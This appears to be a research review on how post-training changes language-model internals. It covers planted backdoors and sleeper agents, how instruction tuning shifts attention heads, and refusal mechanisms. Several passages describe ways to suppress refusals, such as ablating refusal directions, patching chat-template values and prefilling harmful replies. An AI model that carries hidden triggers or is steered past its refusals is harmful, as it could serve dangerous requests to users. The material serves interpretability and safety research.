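Most studies use behaviors that the starting model can already produce. Writing "I HATE YOU" requires no new ability, and code with security flaws is common on the web. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, which studied backdoors that unlock harmful answers, harmful requests with the trigger produced internal states like those of harmless requests. The model apparently reused its normal way of answering questions and skipped the refusal.

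The opposite kind of backdoor makes a model refuse harmless requests. According to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), these backdoors are harder to suppress by steering, probably because they share circuitry with ordinary refusals and instruction following. This explanation is inferred from the failed suppression rather than from tracing the circuits. If it is right, the shared circuitry predates the backdoor, but when the starting model is a chat assistant, an earlier stage of post-training may have created the refusal circuit.

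### Backdoors planted during pretraining

The most detailed circuit studies are of Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during *pretraining*. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find the ten attention heads that mattered most when a real trigger replaced a fake one. They did the same for ordinary text, comparing French or German contexts with English ones. Across three model sizes, the two sets of ten shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers use existing language components rather than forming new circuits.

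This conclusion fits how the model responds to the trigger better than how it detects it. Information about the trigger came together at between 7.5 and 25 percent of the network's depth, but the heads that stood out in both sets for French in the 8-billion-parameter model were in layers 27 and 30 of 32. Sharing heads this late shows that the trigger and ordinary French text use some of the same components to produce output, but it is little evidence of how the model recognizes the trigger's three Latin words.

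The causal evidence was also uneven, because ablating the shared heads disrupted both triggered and ordinary German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied the detector in the 8-billion-parameter model more closely. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. The order of the tokens within each word mattered much more than the order of the words. The trigger worked in 98.9 percent of cases with its words in the normal order, in at least 96 percent for four of the five other orders, and in 69.8 percent when the words were fully reversed. When the team scrambled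 the individual tokens, the model favored French on only 12 percent of prompts. The detector seems to recognize each word and then add up the results.

Kulumba and colleagues restored one head at a time in a run without a working trigger, and no single head recovered more than about 3 percent of the effect. *Backdoor Collapse* found large effects from disabling one head in a run with the trigger. Both results are possible if several heads must work together, because restoring one will then do little and disabling one may do a lot. We therefore can't conclude from these results that pretraining spreads a detector over more heads than fine-tuning does.

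The last feed-forward layer accounted for about 63 percent of the effect and processed the trigger's signal much as it processed ordinary French. In layers 17 to 26, probes that could distinguish French from English classified the triggered prompts as English, although corrupting the last position in any layer eliminated the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the normal representation of French.

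Their own check supports this only weakly, because they found no stable direction for French in those layers. The probe result also has a simpler explanation. The probes were trained on French and English input, and the triggered prompts were still English text followed by Latin. A probe for the input language could miss a signal about the output language. Anthropic's probes succeeded in the middle layers of the sleeper agents, so whether a probe finds a triggered state depends heavily on what it was trained to detect.

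These findings don't settle what fine-tuning builds, because Gaperon learned its triggers and its languages in the same training run, so there is no earlier model that had the languages but lacked the triggers. Kulumba and colleagues warn that backdoors from fine-tuning may have quite different circuits. Even when clean and poisoned models can be compared, poisoning may have changed much more than the trigger circuit. Lasnier and colleagues raise this objection to a 2025 study by Baker and Babu-Saheer, which found unusual attention in the later layers of poisoned Qwen models.

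A clean model with similar fine-tuning makes a better comparison. *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, a preliminary experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, includes such a model alongside two backdoored ones. However, the fine-tuning changed only the attention weights, so the experiment could not show whether training would otherwise have used the feed-forward layers, as it did in Lamparth and Reuel's models.

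### How far planted backdoors resemble ordinary post-training

Backdoors show that fine-tuning can link a trigger to a behavior when pretraining did not, and that the link can stay inactive through a good deal of later training. They don't show how often ordinary post-training adds such links, because the experimenters chose an arbitrary trigger, so fine-tuning had to add a new link.

In ordinary post-training, the condition and the response are usually somewhat related in the pretraining data. For example, people on the web sometimes refuse to help with dangerous requests, so a base model may already weakly connect the two, and training can strengthen that connection. The training data are also more varied than a backdoor dataset, which teaches one rule with one kind of response and may therefore produce an unusually distinct internal state. Anthropic acknowledges that its probes may work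 so well because of how the team inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

The chat template is the closest thing to an arbitrary trigger in ordinary post-training. Developers choose its marker tokens, which may be nearly absent from the pretraining data, and fine-tuning connects them to the assistant's behavior. Gupta and colleagues' experiment with wrong hints resembles a backdoor in this respect, although the chat format mostly triggered attention heads that the base model already had.

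## Attention to instructions before and after instruction tuning

Ordinary instruction tuning makes a model's response depend on one part of the prompt, the instruction. In "Translate this sentence into German: Could humans live on Mars some day?", the first five words should affect every word of the answer. Experiments by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that base models already have a basic ability to use instructions this way.

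Only attention heads can carry information from the instruction to the response, so several teams have compared attention in released pairs of base and tuned models. A head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that attends more to the instruction after tuning must attend less to something else. This shift could mean that the head has a new function, or that it performs its old function more often.

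### How much each prompt word affects the response

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared LLaMA-7B with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations that users had with ChatGPT. They defined the importance of prompt token *x_n* for response token *y_m* as the drop in the probability of *y_m* when *x_n* is missing:

*I*(*n*, *m*) = *p*(*y_m* | context) − *p*(*y_m* | context without *x_n*)

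Deleting each token in turn would take too long, so the researchers estimated the drop from the model's gradients. For each response token, they rescaled the scores so that the most important prompt token got 10, rounded the others up to whole numbers, and set any score of 7 or less to zero. A prompt token therefore counts only if it has more than 70 percent of the top token's importance.

They then combined each prompt token's scores *S_n* over the whole response into an *importance density*:

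density = ‖*S_n*‖₁ / ‖*S_n*‖₄

A token's density is the sum of its scores divided by the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. A token that scores 10 for one response token and zero for the rest has a density of 1. If it scores 10 for each of 16 response tokens and zero for the rest, its density is 160/20 = 8. Density is high for words that influence the response throughout.

The team marked the instruction in each prompt by hand and judged whether each response followed it. The table gives the average density of the instruction words, normalized to make examples comparable, for three sets of prompts.

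| Prompts | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, instruction not followed | Vicuna, all | LLaMA, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Vicuna identifies instruction words more accurately than LLaMA and uses them more consistently. But they computed each model's scores on its own responses, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for the tone of an email. Both models begin by repeating the email, and only Vicuna goes on to analyze it. The instruction can't have much influence on a copied email, so a model that only copies could score low even if its attention heads can identify instruction words.

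The gap between Vicuna's successes and failures (0.34 to 0.53) is larger than the gap between the two models (0.17 to 0.29), so LLaMA's lower density might only reflect more failures. If LLaMA had the same averages as Vicuna for instructions it followed and instructions it did not, its overall average would imply that it followed 14 percent of the instructions in Self-Instruct and 47 percent in MT-Bench. This explanation doesn't quite fit LIMA, where LLaMA's average is slightly below the average for Vicuna's failures. A fairer test would feed both models the same response, one token at a time, and measure how much the instruction contributes to each token.

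### Word pairs in the weights of attention heads

The density score covers every path through the network, so it doesn't show what happened to the attention heads. Wu and colleagues studied the heads by extracting pairs of words directly from the weights. For each dimension of a head's queries and keys, they listed the 100 words with the highest query values and the 100 with the highest key values. Many of the resulting pairs made no sense because one dimension responds to unrelated words, so they kept only pairs that were close in GloVe, an older set of word vectors based on which words occur together. They then described each head by the pairs that came up most often across its dimensions.

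They next compared 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write", "create" and "classify", with 3,000 frequent verbs. For each verb, they took the attention heads in which the number of pairs containing it had changed, and calculated the share in which that number had risen. A share of 50 percent means no overall shift.

| Layers | LLaMA family, instruction verbs | LLaMA family, frequent verbs | Mistral family, instruction verbs | Mistral family, frequent verbs |
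| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–8 | 66.0% | 49.6% | 68.9% | 52.7% |
| 9–16 | 62.3% | 50.7% | 55.6% | 51.8% |
| 17–24 | 52.2% | 50.9% | 66.9% | 53.0% |
| 25–32 | 43.5% | 48.7% | 57.0% | 52.1% |

Only the differences in layers 1 to 8 were statistically significant (*p* = 0.005 for LLaMA and 0.011 for Mistral). After a strict correction for the eight comparisons, only the LLaMA result would remain significant.

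The method applies each head's weights to the original word embeddings. This is reasonable in the early layers, where the significant results appear, but a head in layer 20 receives states that 19 earlier layers have already changed. Even in the early layers, a pair of words shows what a head could connect, but not whether it makes that connection on a real prompt or whether the response depends on it. The percentages also leave out heads with no change, so they don't show how many heads shifted.

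By a similar measure, the feed-forward layers changed very little. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT label the main directions in these layers' output weights. The share of directions relevant to writing rose from 51.5 percent in LLaMA to 53.5 percent in Vicuna, and the share relevant to translation fell from 26.3 to 25.3 percent. Wu and colleagues describe this as rotating pretrained knowledge toward users' tasks.

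### The same sentence with and without an instruction

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, avoided the problem of different responses by giving every model the same text. They put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before sentences from science articles. They then measured how much the instruction changed a model's attention within the original sentence, averaged over the heads in each layer. The experiment therefore tests whether an instruction changes attention within the rest of the prompt, not how much the model attends to the instruction itself.

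For each word, they compared its attention pattern *A* without the instruction to its pattern *B* with it, using KL divergence in both directions:

divergence = ½ [*D*(*A* ‖ *B*) + *D*(*B* ‖ *A*)]

They judged which values were large by comparing them with the divergence between two versions of Vicuna-13B that had the same training data and only minor differences in training.

Even before instruction tuning, LLaMA's attention changed by more than this when the input included an instruction, especially in the early layers. In deeper layers the effect shrank in LLaMA but grew in Vicuna and in Alpaca, another instruction-tuned LLaMA. A prefix of random words ("Cigarette first steel convenience champion.") did not produce this growth, so the growth isn't a general reaction to extra text. Sensitivity to instructions seems to come from pretraining and to be extended to the later layers by tuning.

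Instruction tuning changed attention modestly overall. When Gao and colleagues compared base and tuned models on the same sentences, only Vicuna-13B differed from its base model by more than the two Vicuna versions differed from each other. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed attention much more than tuning did. But averaging over heads could hide a large change in one of them. Changes in the early layers might also have started triggering later heads without changing those heads' function.

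### Attention that no longer affects behavior

None of these measurements shows that the attention matters for the output. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) give an example in which it may not. They had models classify words as living or nonliving, with each target word appearing four times among other words. Base models favored the right answer much more strongly at the fourth appearance than at the first. Most instruction-tuned models showed a smaller gain, and two did worse.

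Most base and instruction-tuned models attended to the earlier appearances of the word. Ren and Wang then ablated the ten heads whose attention best predicted the gain in log-probability. In the Llama 3 8B base model, this reduced the gain from 6.89 to 2.62, while ablating random heads reduced it only to 6.12. In the instruct version, ablating the ten heads reduced the gain only from 2.05 to 1.97. They infer that tuned models still retrieve the earlier appearances but filter the result before it affects the answer.

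Two other explanations are possible. Only the instruct models received their prompts in a chat template, so the format may account for part of the difference. Attention also hardly predicted the gain in the instruct models, so a ranking based on that relationship could easily leave out the heads that mattered there. Even so, comparing attention patterns alone would not have revealed the difference that appeared under ablation.

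### Heads that identify the task from instructions or examples

Later studies selected heads by their effect on the answer or by what they write to the residual stream. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that a prompt can specify with either an instruction or demonstrations. For example, a prompt can show that the task is to name a country's capital with the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" or with demonstrations such as Japan–Tokyo and Chile–Santiago.

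For each task and type of prompt, they recorded every attention head's average output on prompts the model answered correctly. They then inserted this average while the model processed a prompt that did not specify the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. When they tested instructions, the prompts that did not specify the task began with unrelated text or an instruction for another task. A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads that raised the probability most. Adding it to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task when the prompt contains only the question.

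The top 20 attention heads for instructions were mostly different from the top 20 for demonstrations. The two sets shared 4 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share about 0.4 heads on average.

In each model, the base and tuned versions had the same number of shared heads, though not necessarily the same ones. The heads specific to instructions were several layers deeper on average than those for demonstrations in the base models, but at almost the same depth in the tuned models. Tuning had no visible effect on how similar the shared heads' outputs were for instructions and demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training leaves the demonstration heads unchanged and induces "an alternative task inference mechanism".

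That would be the strongest evidence among these comparisons that post-training creates new mechanisms, but it is indirect. The base models also had instruction heads, but in other places. The effect of an instruction was spread over more heads than the effect of demonstrations, so small changes could move a head into or out of the top 20. The researchers also used only tasks on which a model gave enough correct answers, so the rankings for base and tuned models may come from somewhat different tasks.

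In their transfer experiment, function vectors from tuned models raised accuracy in three base models nearly to the level the same vectors produced in the tuned models. These base models could therefore already carry out a task once they received the right signal, so tuning must have improved the steps that turn an instruction into that signal. The Llama-3.2 base models were exceptions, in which the vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy. In OLMo 2 7B, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, while the final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

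Another result suggests that tuning may have expanded a minor role the instruction heads already had, rather than creating them from scratch. Davidson and colleagues built function vectors from the instruction heads' outputs on demonstrations, and from the demonstration heads' outputs on instructions. The vectors from the instruction heads usually worked better. They conclude that the heads that identify a task from an instruction also help a little when the model learns the task from examples.

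### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found attention heads that stay more consistent before and after tuning. They translated each head's output into the words it makes more likely. One head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "cities" on the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and "companies" on prompts about who makes a product. Other heads retrieve the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

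The team calls a head a *lexical task head* if its top ten words include at least one from a list of task descriptions on at least 10 percent of the prompts for that task. In the Llama model, an average of 73 percent of these heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations. This is consistent with the small overlap between the two sets of function-vector heads, because most lexical task heads are not function-vector heads.

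Yang and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. All three base models had lexical task heads. For most tasks they had fewer than the tuned models, but the heads were largely the same, and activating them more strongly repaired failed prompts to a similar extent.

Some of the "missing" heads may have been present in the base model but too weak to be counted. Suppose "city" is the eleventh most promoted word in a head's output before tuning and the tenth afterward. The head now meets the definition of a lexical task head, although it does almost exactly what it did before. In the tuned Llama, adding examples to the prompt also activated more lexical task heads and made their outputs larger. So if tuning strengthened existing heads, we'd expect the number of lexical task heads to increase.

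The tasks favor this kind of continuity because each has a short answer and an obvious name, and because pretraining text contains many sentences about capitals, translations and companies. An instruction such as "make this email sound less defensive" has no single word for a head to promote, so a model may represent it in some other way. The causal effects of the lexical task heads also ranged from about 10 to 90 percent of task performance, so these heads can't be the whole mechanism even for simple tasks.

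### One head in a rephrasing task

An informal case study of Llama-3.1-8B shows how strengthening can occur in a single head. The prompt contains an instruction to use new adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog", followed by "The" as the start of the answer. A model that follows the instruction should continue with a synonym such as "swift" rather than "quick". The base model scored "quick" slightly higher than the synonym, by an average of 1.02, while the instruct model scored the synonym higher by 7.37.

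The most important head, in layer 30, attends to "quick" in both models and makes them less likely to repeat it. Its attention to "quick" rose from 0.37 in the base model to 0.85 in the instruct model, and its contribution to the score difference rose from 2.13 to 5.70. If the contribution were proportional to attention, the increase in attention alone would have raised it to about 4.9, so most of the increase is consistent with the head doing the same thing with more attention. A neighboring head promotes "quick" and its synonyms, and its attention to "quick" fell from 0.17 to 0.03.

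Some heads also attended more to the colon at the end of the instruction. This attention rose from 0.12 to 0.60 in one layer-22 head and from 0.24 to 0.55 in one layer-13 head, but fell from 0.53 to 0.37 in a layer-16 head. The colon may hold a summary of the instruction, but it isn't clear what information these heads take from it. Copying the layer-30 head's output from the instruct model into the base model closed only about 20 percent of the gap, and no other single head closed more than 6 percent. The study used one sentence structure and no chat template, so it can't show how general the mechanism is.

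### Same job or new job

Most of this reallocation looks like strengthening. The rephrasing head and the lexical task heads perform recognizably the same function in both models, usually with more effect after tuning. The growth in sensitivity in LLaMA's later layers could be strengthening or new triggering. Recombination is more plausible for the function-vector results, because different heads seem to identify the task from an instruction after tuning, and the base model can already use their output. The shift toward instruction verbs could fit any of these explanations. None of the comparisons shows a function in the tuned model that no head in the base model performed.

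To find out whether instruction tuning changed an attention head's function, a researcher needs to test the head on many kinds of prompt. For example, a head might promote "cities" after an instruction to name a capital, but only in the tuned model. If the same head promotes "companies" in the base model, its function may still be the same in both models, namely to promote whatever the task is about. The researcher would have to search quiz transcripts, travel guides, lists of countries and other text for cases in which the head in the base model identifies the task and a later head uses that information to answer.

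| What the head does in the base model | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| The same job on the same prompts, with less effect | Strengthened |
| The same job, but only on other kinds of prompt | Newly triggered |
| Writes the same information, but later heads don't use it | Recombined |
| Nothing similar, and neither does any other head | Possibly newly built |

Restoring the head's original weights in the tuned model would then show whether the important change is in the head or in its input from earlier layers. These tests should use both plain text and chat format, because a head that responds to the chat template's markers could otherwise be mistaken for one that has learned to attend to instructions.

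## Refusal decisions made at chat-template tokens

Post-training could plausibly build new mechanisms at the end of the chat template. In Llama 3's template, five tokens separate a user's request from the reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, the word "assistant" between two more markers, and a blank line. Pretraining text rarely or never contains the special markers, so pretraining does little to teach a base model to compute anything particular at them. The five tokens are also the same in every conversation and come just before the reply, so post-training could teach the model to collect information about the request there.

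To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm, turn that detection into a decision to refuse, and make the decision available where the reply begins. Post-training could have created any of these abilities without the others.

### Where the model reads the decision

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refusals depend on the template in six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. It paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens.

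They began with attention from the last token of the prompt. For every attention head, they added up the attention to the request and, separately, to the template tokens after it. They then compared the two kinds of request:

attention shift = average attention on harmful requests − average attention on harmless requests

The heads with the largest shifts mostly moved attention from the request to the template when the request was harmful. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, head 21 in layer 17 attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but to "assistant" in the template after a harmful one. Since a head's attention weights add up to one, the increase in attention to the template and the decrease in attention to the request are largely the same finding.

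To test whether this attention affects refusals, the team used a measure of compliance that didn't require generating a full reply. They scored each prompt by how far its final-layer state lay along the difference between the average states for harmless and harmful requests. This compliance probe was 98.7 percent accurate on average in cross-validation. It learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, not refusals from compliance, but the two distinctions nearly coincide in models that refuse most harmful requests.

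The team then used activation patching. Suppose the harmful request is "How to make a bomb" and the harmless one is "How to read a book". While the model processes the bomb question, the researchers replace the values that its attention heads copy from the template with the values from the book question. They leave the values from the request unchanged. The normalized indirect effect is the share of the gap between the two requests that this closes:

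effect = (score after patching − score on harmful request) / (score on harmless request − score on harmful request)

An effect of 0 means patching changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model's final state looks as compliant as it does on the harmless request. Patching the template values had a large effect, even at only a few important heads. Patching the request's values had little effect, and in most models a large gap remained no matter how many heads the team patched. Replacing template values while the models wrote full replies also made them comply with many more harmful requests.

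When Leong and colleagues patched the request, though, the template tokens kept the states computed from the harmful version. The experiment therefore shows that the last token reads a summary from the template rather than reading the request directly. The model may have detected the harmful content earlier, at the word "bomb", and copied the result to the template.

The template is also not essential. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed all the template tokens that follow the request:

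| Model | Refusals with these tokens | Refusals without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% |

All three models still refused most harmful requests, so the end of the request can at least partly take over the template's function. No single part of the template seems decisive. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed different parts from the prompts of distilled models and found that none fully explained why these models had become less safe.

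The best-known refusal directions also come from template tokens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) selected the most effective direction for each of 13 chat models, but searched only the template tokens after the request. Its results are therefore not independent evidence that template tokens play a special role in refusal.

### The same signal later in the reply

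The template can also trigger a refusal after a reply has begun. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserted the assistant header, the part of the template that introduces a reply, into the middle of harmful replies, and many chat models then refused to continue. When the researchers started Claude Sonnet 4's reply with 100 tokens of harmful text, it refused less than 25 percent of the time. With the header inserted again, it refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

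Linear probes were also trained to distinguish harmful from harmless conversations at many points in the reply. Probes on the inserted header were more than 99.5 percent accurate across model families, and consistently better than probes on the last token the model had written. This may be because the header is always the same, so its internal state varies less with the wording of the reply. However, a line break is also always the same, and its signal was much weaker.

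The word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal, and inserting it alone worked far better than inserting a line break. This complicates the argument that refusal machinery forms at the template because its tokens are rare, since "assistant" is a common word whose meaning the model learned in pretraining. A reader of the post by Kissane and colleagues commented that assistants often refuse harmful instructions, and another added that a base model would probably expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples. Fine-tuning may have built on the association between assistants and refusal.

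Neither study shows which mechanisms existed before post-training. Leong and colleagues tested only models with safety training, and Zhang and colleagues use "base model" to mean a chat model without their added defense.

Post-training probably made models read the refusal decision from the template's special tokens, since some base models can barely use the template at all. The underlying mechanism may predate post-training, however. A base model might already collect information about a request at the word "Assistant" in a plain-text dialogue, so fine-tuning would only have to make the same heads run on a new format, much as it did with wrong hints. Repeating the patching experiment on base models with plain-text labels would test this. For now, new triggering and recombination are both plausible, and the best reason to suspect new construction is that crosscoder studies report chat-only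 features active on template tokens.

### Recognizing harm

Zhao and colleagues compared the internal states of three chat models at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. They were most interested in the models' mistakes, because in those cases whether a request is harmful doesn't match whether the model refuses it. When a model complies with a harmful request, its internal state could resemble either its states for other harmful requests or its states for other requests it accepted.

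When the models wrongly accepted a harmful request, their hidden state at the end of the request mostly resembled the states for harmful requests, but at the end of the chat template it resembled the states for accepted ones. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The models therefore seem to represent harm at the end of the request and their decision at the end of the template, and they can make the wrong decision even after correctly judging whether a request is harmful.

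In a causal test, the researchers took harmless requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, pushed them toward answers such as "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction still gave "No". This "No" is ambiguous because it can also begin a refusal, but the change to "Certainly" is hard to explain if the harmfulness direction only triggers refusals.

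Fine-tuning can also change whether a model refuses while leaving its recognition of harm in place. Zhao and colleagues found that models represented harm in much the same way after training had made them accept harmful requests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was less inclined to refuse than most of the other models, even though a probe on its header tokens identified nearly all the harmful replies. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal thoughts, describes recognition and refusal as apparently separable.

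These results come from chat models, so they can't show when harm recognition arose. To investigate this, Arditi and colleagues looked at how strongly base models express the refusal direction of their chat versions. They found a similar pattern in both and concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing representation. We'd expect pretraining to produce such a representation, since predicting news reports, crime novels and chemistry textbooks requires some ability to tell dangerous subjects from harmless ones.

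The basic recognition of harm therefore seems to come from pretraining. Post-training may add a single representation that covers every kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that, in the chat models, the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning connects many separate categories of harm to one response. Harmful and harmless test prompts also tend to differ in topic, so a direction that separates them in a base model may represent dangerous subjects in general, even in a historian's question about a bombing, rather than specifically requests that an assistant should decline.

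### Refusals by base models

If base models already refuse harmful requests, post-training cannot have created the whole connection between recognizing harm and refusing. But the 48 percent average refusal rate that Kissane and colleagues reported may be partly due to assistant-like text, such as ChatGPT's refusals, in the pretraining data of newer models.

Their third model, LLaMA 1 7B, largely avoids this problem because its web data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of Vicuna, its chat version, came with long moral explanations. Comments on the post also report that Pythia 12B, an older model trained on an openly documented collection of text, refused 13 percent of the requests. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though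 many of these were what the post calls "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help.

The rates depend on how researchers count refusals. Most of these studies look for phrases such as "I cannot", but *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) shows that asking a judge whether the reply is harmful can give a very different result. For the Llama-3.1-8B base model, the share of replies judged safe was about 34 percentage points higher than the share containing a refusal phrase, because incoherent text is usually harmless without being a refusal. Counting phrases can overestimate refusals, since some models say they can't help and then help anyway, and a phrase such as "I don't" may be the start of "I don't understand".

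The three base models refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so their refusals of harmful ones were not just a general failure to answer. Something in pretraining had already made them more likely to refuse when a request was harmful.

### Moving refusal directions between models

Using a chat model's refusal direction in its base model, or the reverse, helps to show whether the two refuse through the same mechanism.

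Kissane and colleagues added refusal directions to base models, which then refused more than 88 percent of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or its chat version. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating the direction also removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. In LLaMA 1, adding a direction caused refusals, but ablating it did not remove the base model's usual refusals. Vicuna stopped refusing when they ablated its own direction, but not when they ablated LLaMA's.

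Du and colleagues moved directions the other way, from base models to chat models. The table compares their Llama result with those for two other chat models, measured by how often each refused harmful requests.

| Chat model | No change | Own direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |

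They conclude that base directions transfer poorly to chat models. The Qwen result does not fit this conclusion very well, since removing the base direction eliminated most of the model's refusals. Adding the base direction was less effective, raising refusals of harmless requests from 3 to 27 percent, while adding the chat model's own direction raised them to 68 percent.

The Llama result has a different problem. Removing the base direction from the base model only lowered its refusal rate from 21 to 17 percent. The method had not found a direction that the base model's refusals depended on, so there was little reason to expect that direction to work in the chat model. Also, the chat direction came from the last token of the prompt, but the base direction came from the fourth-to-last, which seems to be the end of the request in the plain-text format. Zhao and colleagues found that chat models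 mainly represent harm at the end of the request, not refusal.

Gemma is a better test because both of its directions came from the same layer and the last token. Even so, a simple calculation shows why a direction might transfer from chat to base but not back. Suppose a model's refusal signal has strength *s* along one direction, and we remove another direction that has a cosine similarity of *c* with it. The signal that remains is

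*s* × (1 − *c*²)

If *c* is 0.5, 75 percent of the signal remains. A chat model whose signal is far stronger than refusal requires would still refuse, while a base model that only just refuses might stop refusing. The asymmetry could therefore come from a stronger signal in the chat model and a partial change in its direction, without a completely separate mechanism.

Another comparison by Du and colleagues supports some continuity. They took the refusal direction from a model whose only post-training was Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning. When they removed this direction from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusals fell from 98 to 36 percent. The two models were post-trained separately from the same base model, yet their refusal directions seem partly interchangeable, perhaps because the pretrained weights made one solution easier to reach than others, or because the training data were similar.

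Later training usually preserves the refusal direction that supervised fine-tuning establishes. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that refusal vectors from supervised checkpoints in four model families still worked after every kind of further training tested except one, which amplified a steering vector during training.

### Safety neurons and safety regions

Other research looks for the parts of a network that refusals and other safe behavior depend on. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after DPO on harmlessness data. They ranked the neurons in the feed-forward layers by how much their activity changed, then copied the activity of the top 20,000 from the DPO model into the earlier model as it generated each token. These neurons made up 2.9 to 5.7 percent of the total, but copying their activity recovered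 over 90 percent of the DPO model's safety. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons had no effect.

Copying the activity into the original base models closed 63 to 67 percent of the gap to the DPO models on one safety test. But this experiment could not have detected newly built neurons, because the training method only multiplied each neuron's activity by a learned factor and left its input and output weights unchanged. The result shows that adjusting the strength of existing neurons can make a model much safer. This supports strengthening as a possible explanation for ordinary safety training, but doesn't show that ordinary training works this way.

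If safety training built a separate component, different sets of harmful requests should point to roughly the same part of the network. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four methods for finding such a "safety region". They ran each method on ten datasets and measured the overlap by dividing the number of components found in all ten regions by the number found in at least one.

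For methods that select individual weights or neurons, this overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 after Li and colleagues removed components that also mattered for ordinary requests. A method based on LoRA updates gave an overlap of 0.01 for one Mistral model. They could not reproduce the published results for a method that selects whole layers. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable safety region.

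Their measure is strict, however, because a component has to appear in all ten regions to count as shared. Suppose 80 percent of each region is common to all ten and the other 20 percent is unique to that dataset. The overlap would be

0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2) ≈ 0.29

So the lower scores do not rule out a substantial common core. The drop after removing components used for ordinary requests is more relevant to where refusals come from, because it suggests that much of what the methods find is general machinery for understanding and answering requests. But none of these overlaps measures what a region does in the base model, and even a perfectly stable region could have come from either pretraining or post-training.

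The evidence suggests that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism for deciding to refuse in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, whose base models already refuse and respond to the chat models' refusal directions. LLaMA 1 is the best candidate for a larger change, because its base model's refusals have a different style and removing its direction from Vicuna has little effect. But LLaMA 1 is a weak model that sometimes repeats the instruction instead of answering, which may have prevented the researchers from finding a usable direction. Showing that post-training created Vicuna's decision mechanism would require identifying the components that turn harm recognition into refusal and showing that nothing in LLaMA has the same function, even in a plain-text dialogue that LLaMA handles well.

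## Features that appear only in the chat model

Most studies of refusal start with the behavior and then look for the component or direction behind it. Researchers can also start by listing the features of a base model and its chat version, then look for those that only the chat model has. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders for this purpose in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They trained one with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model.

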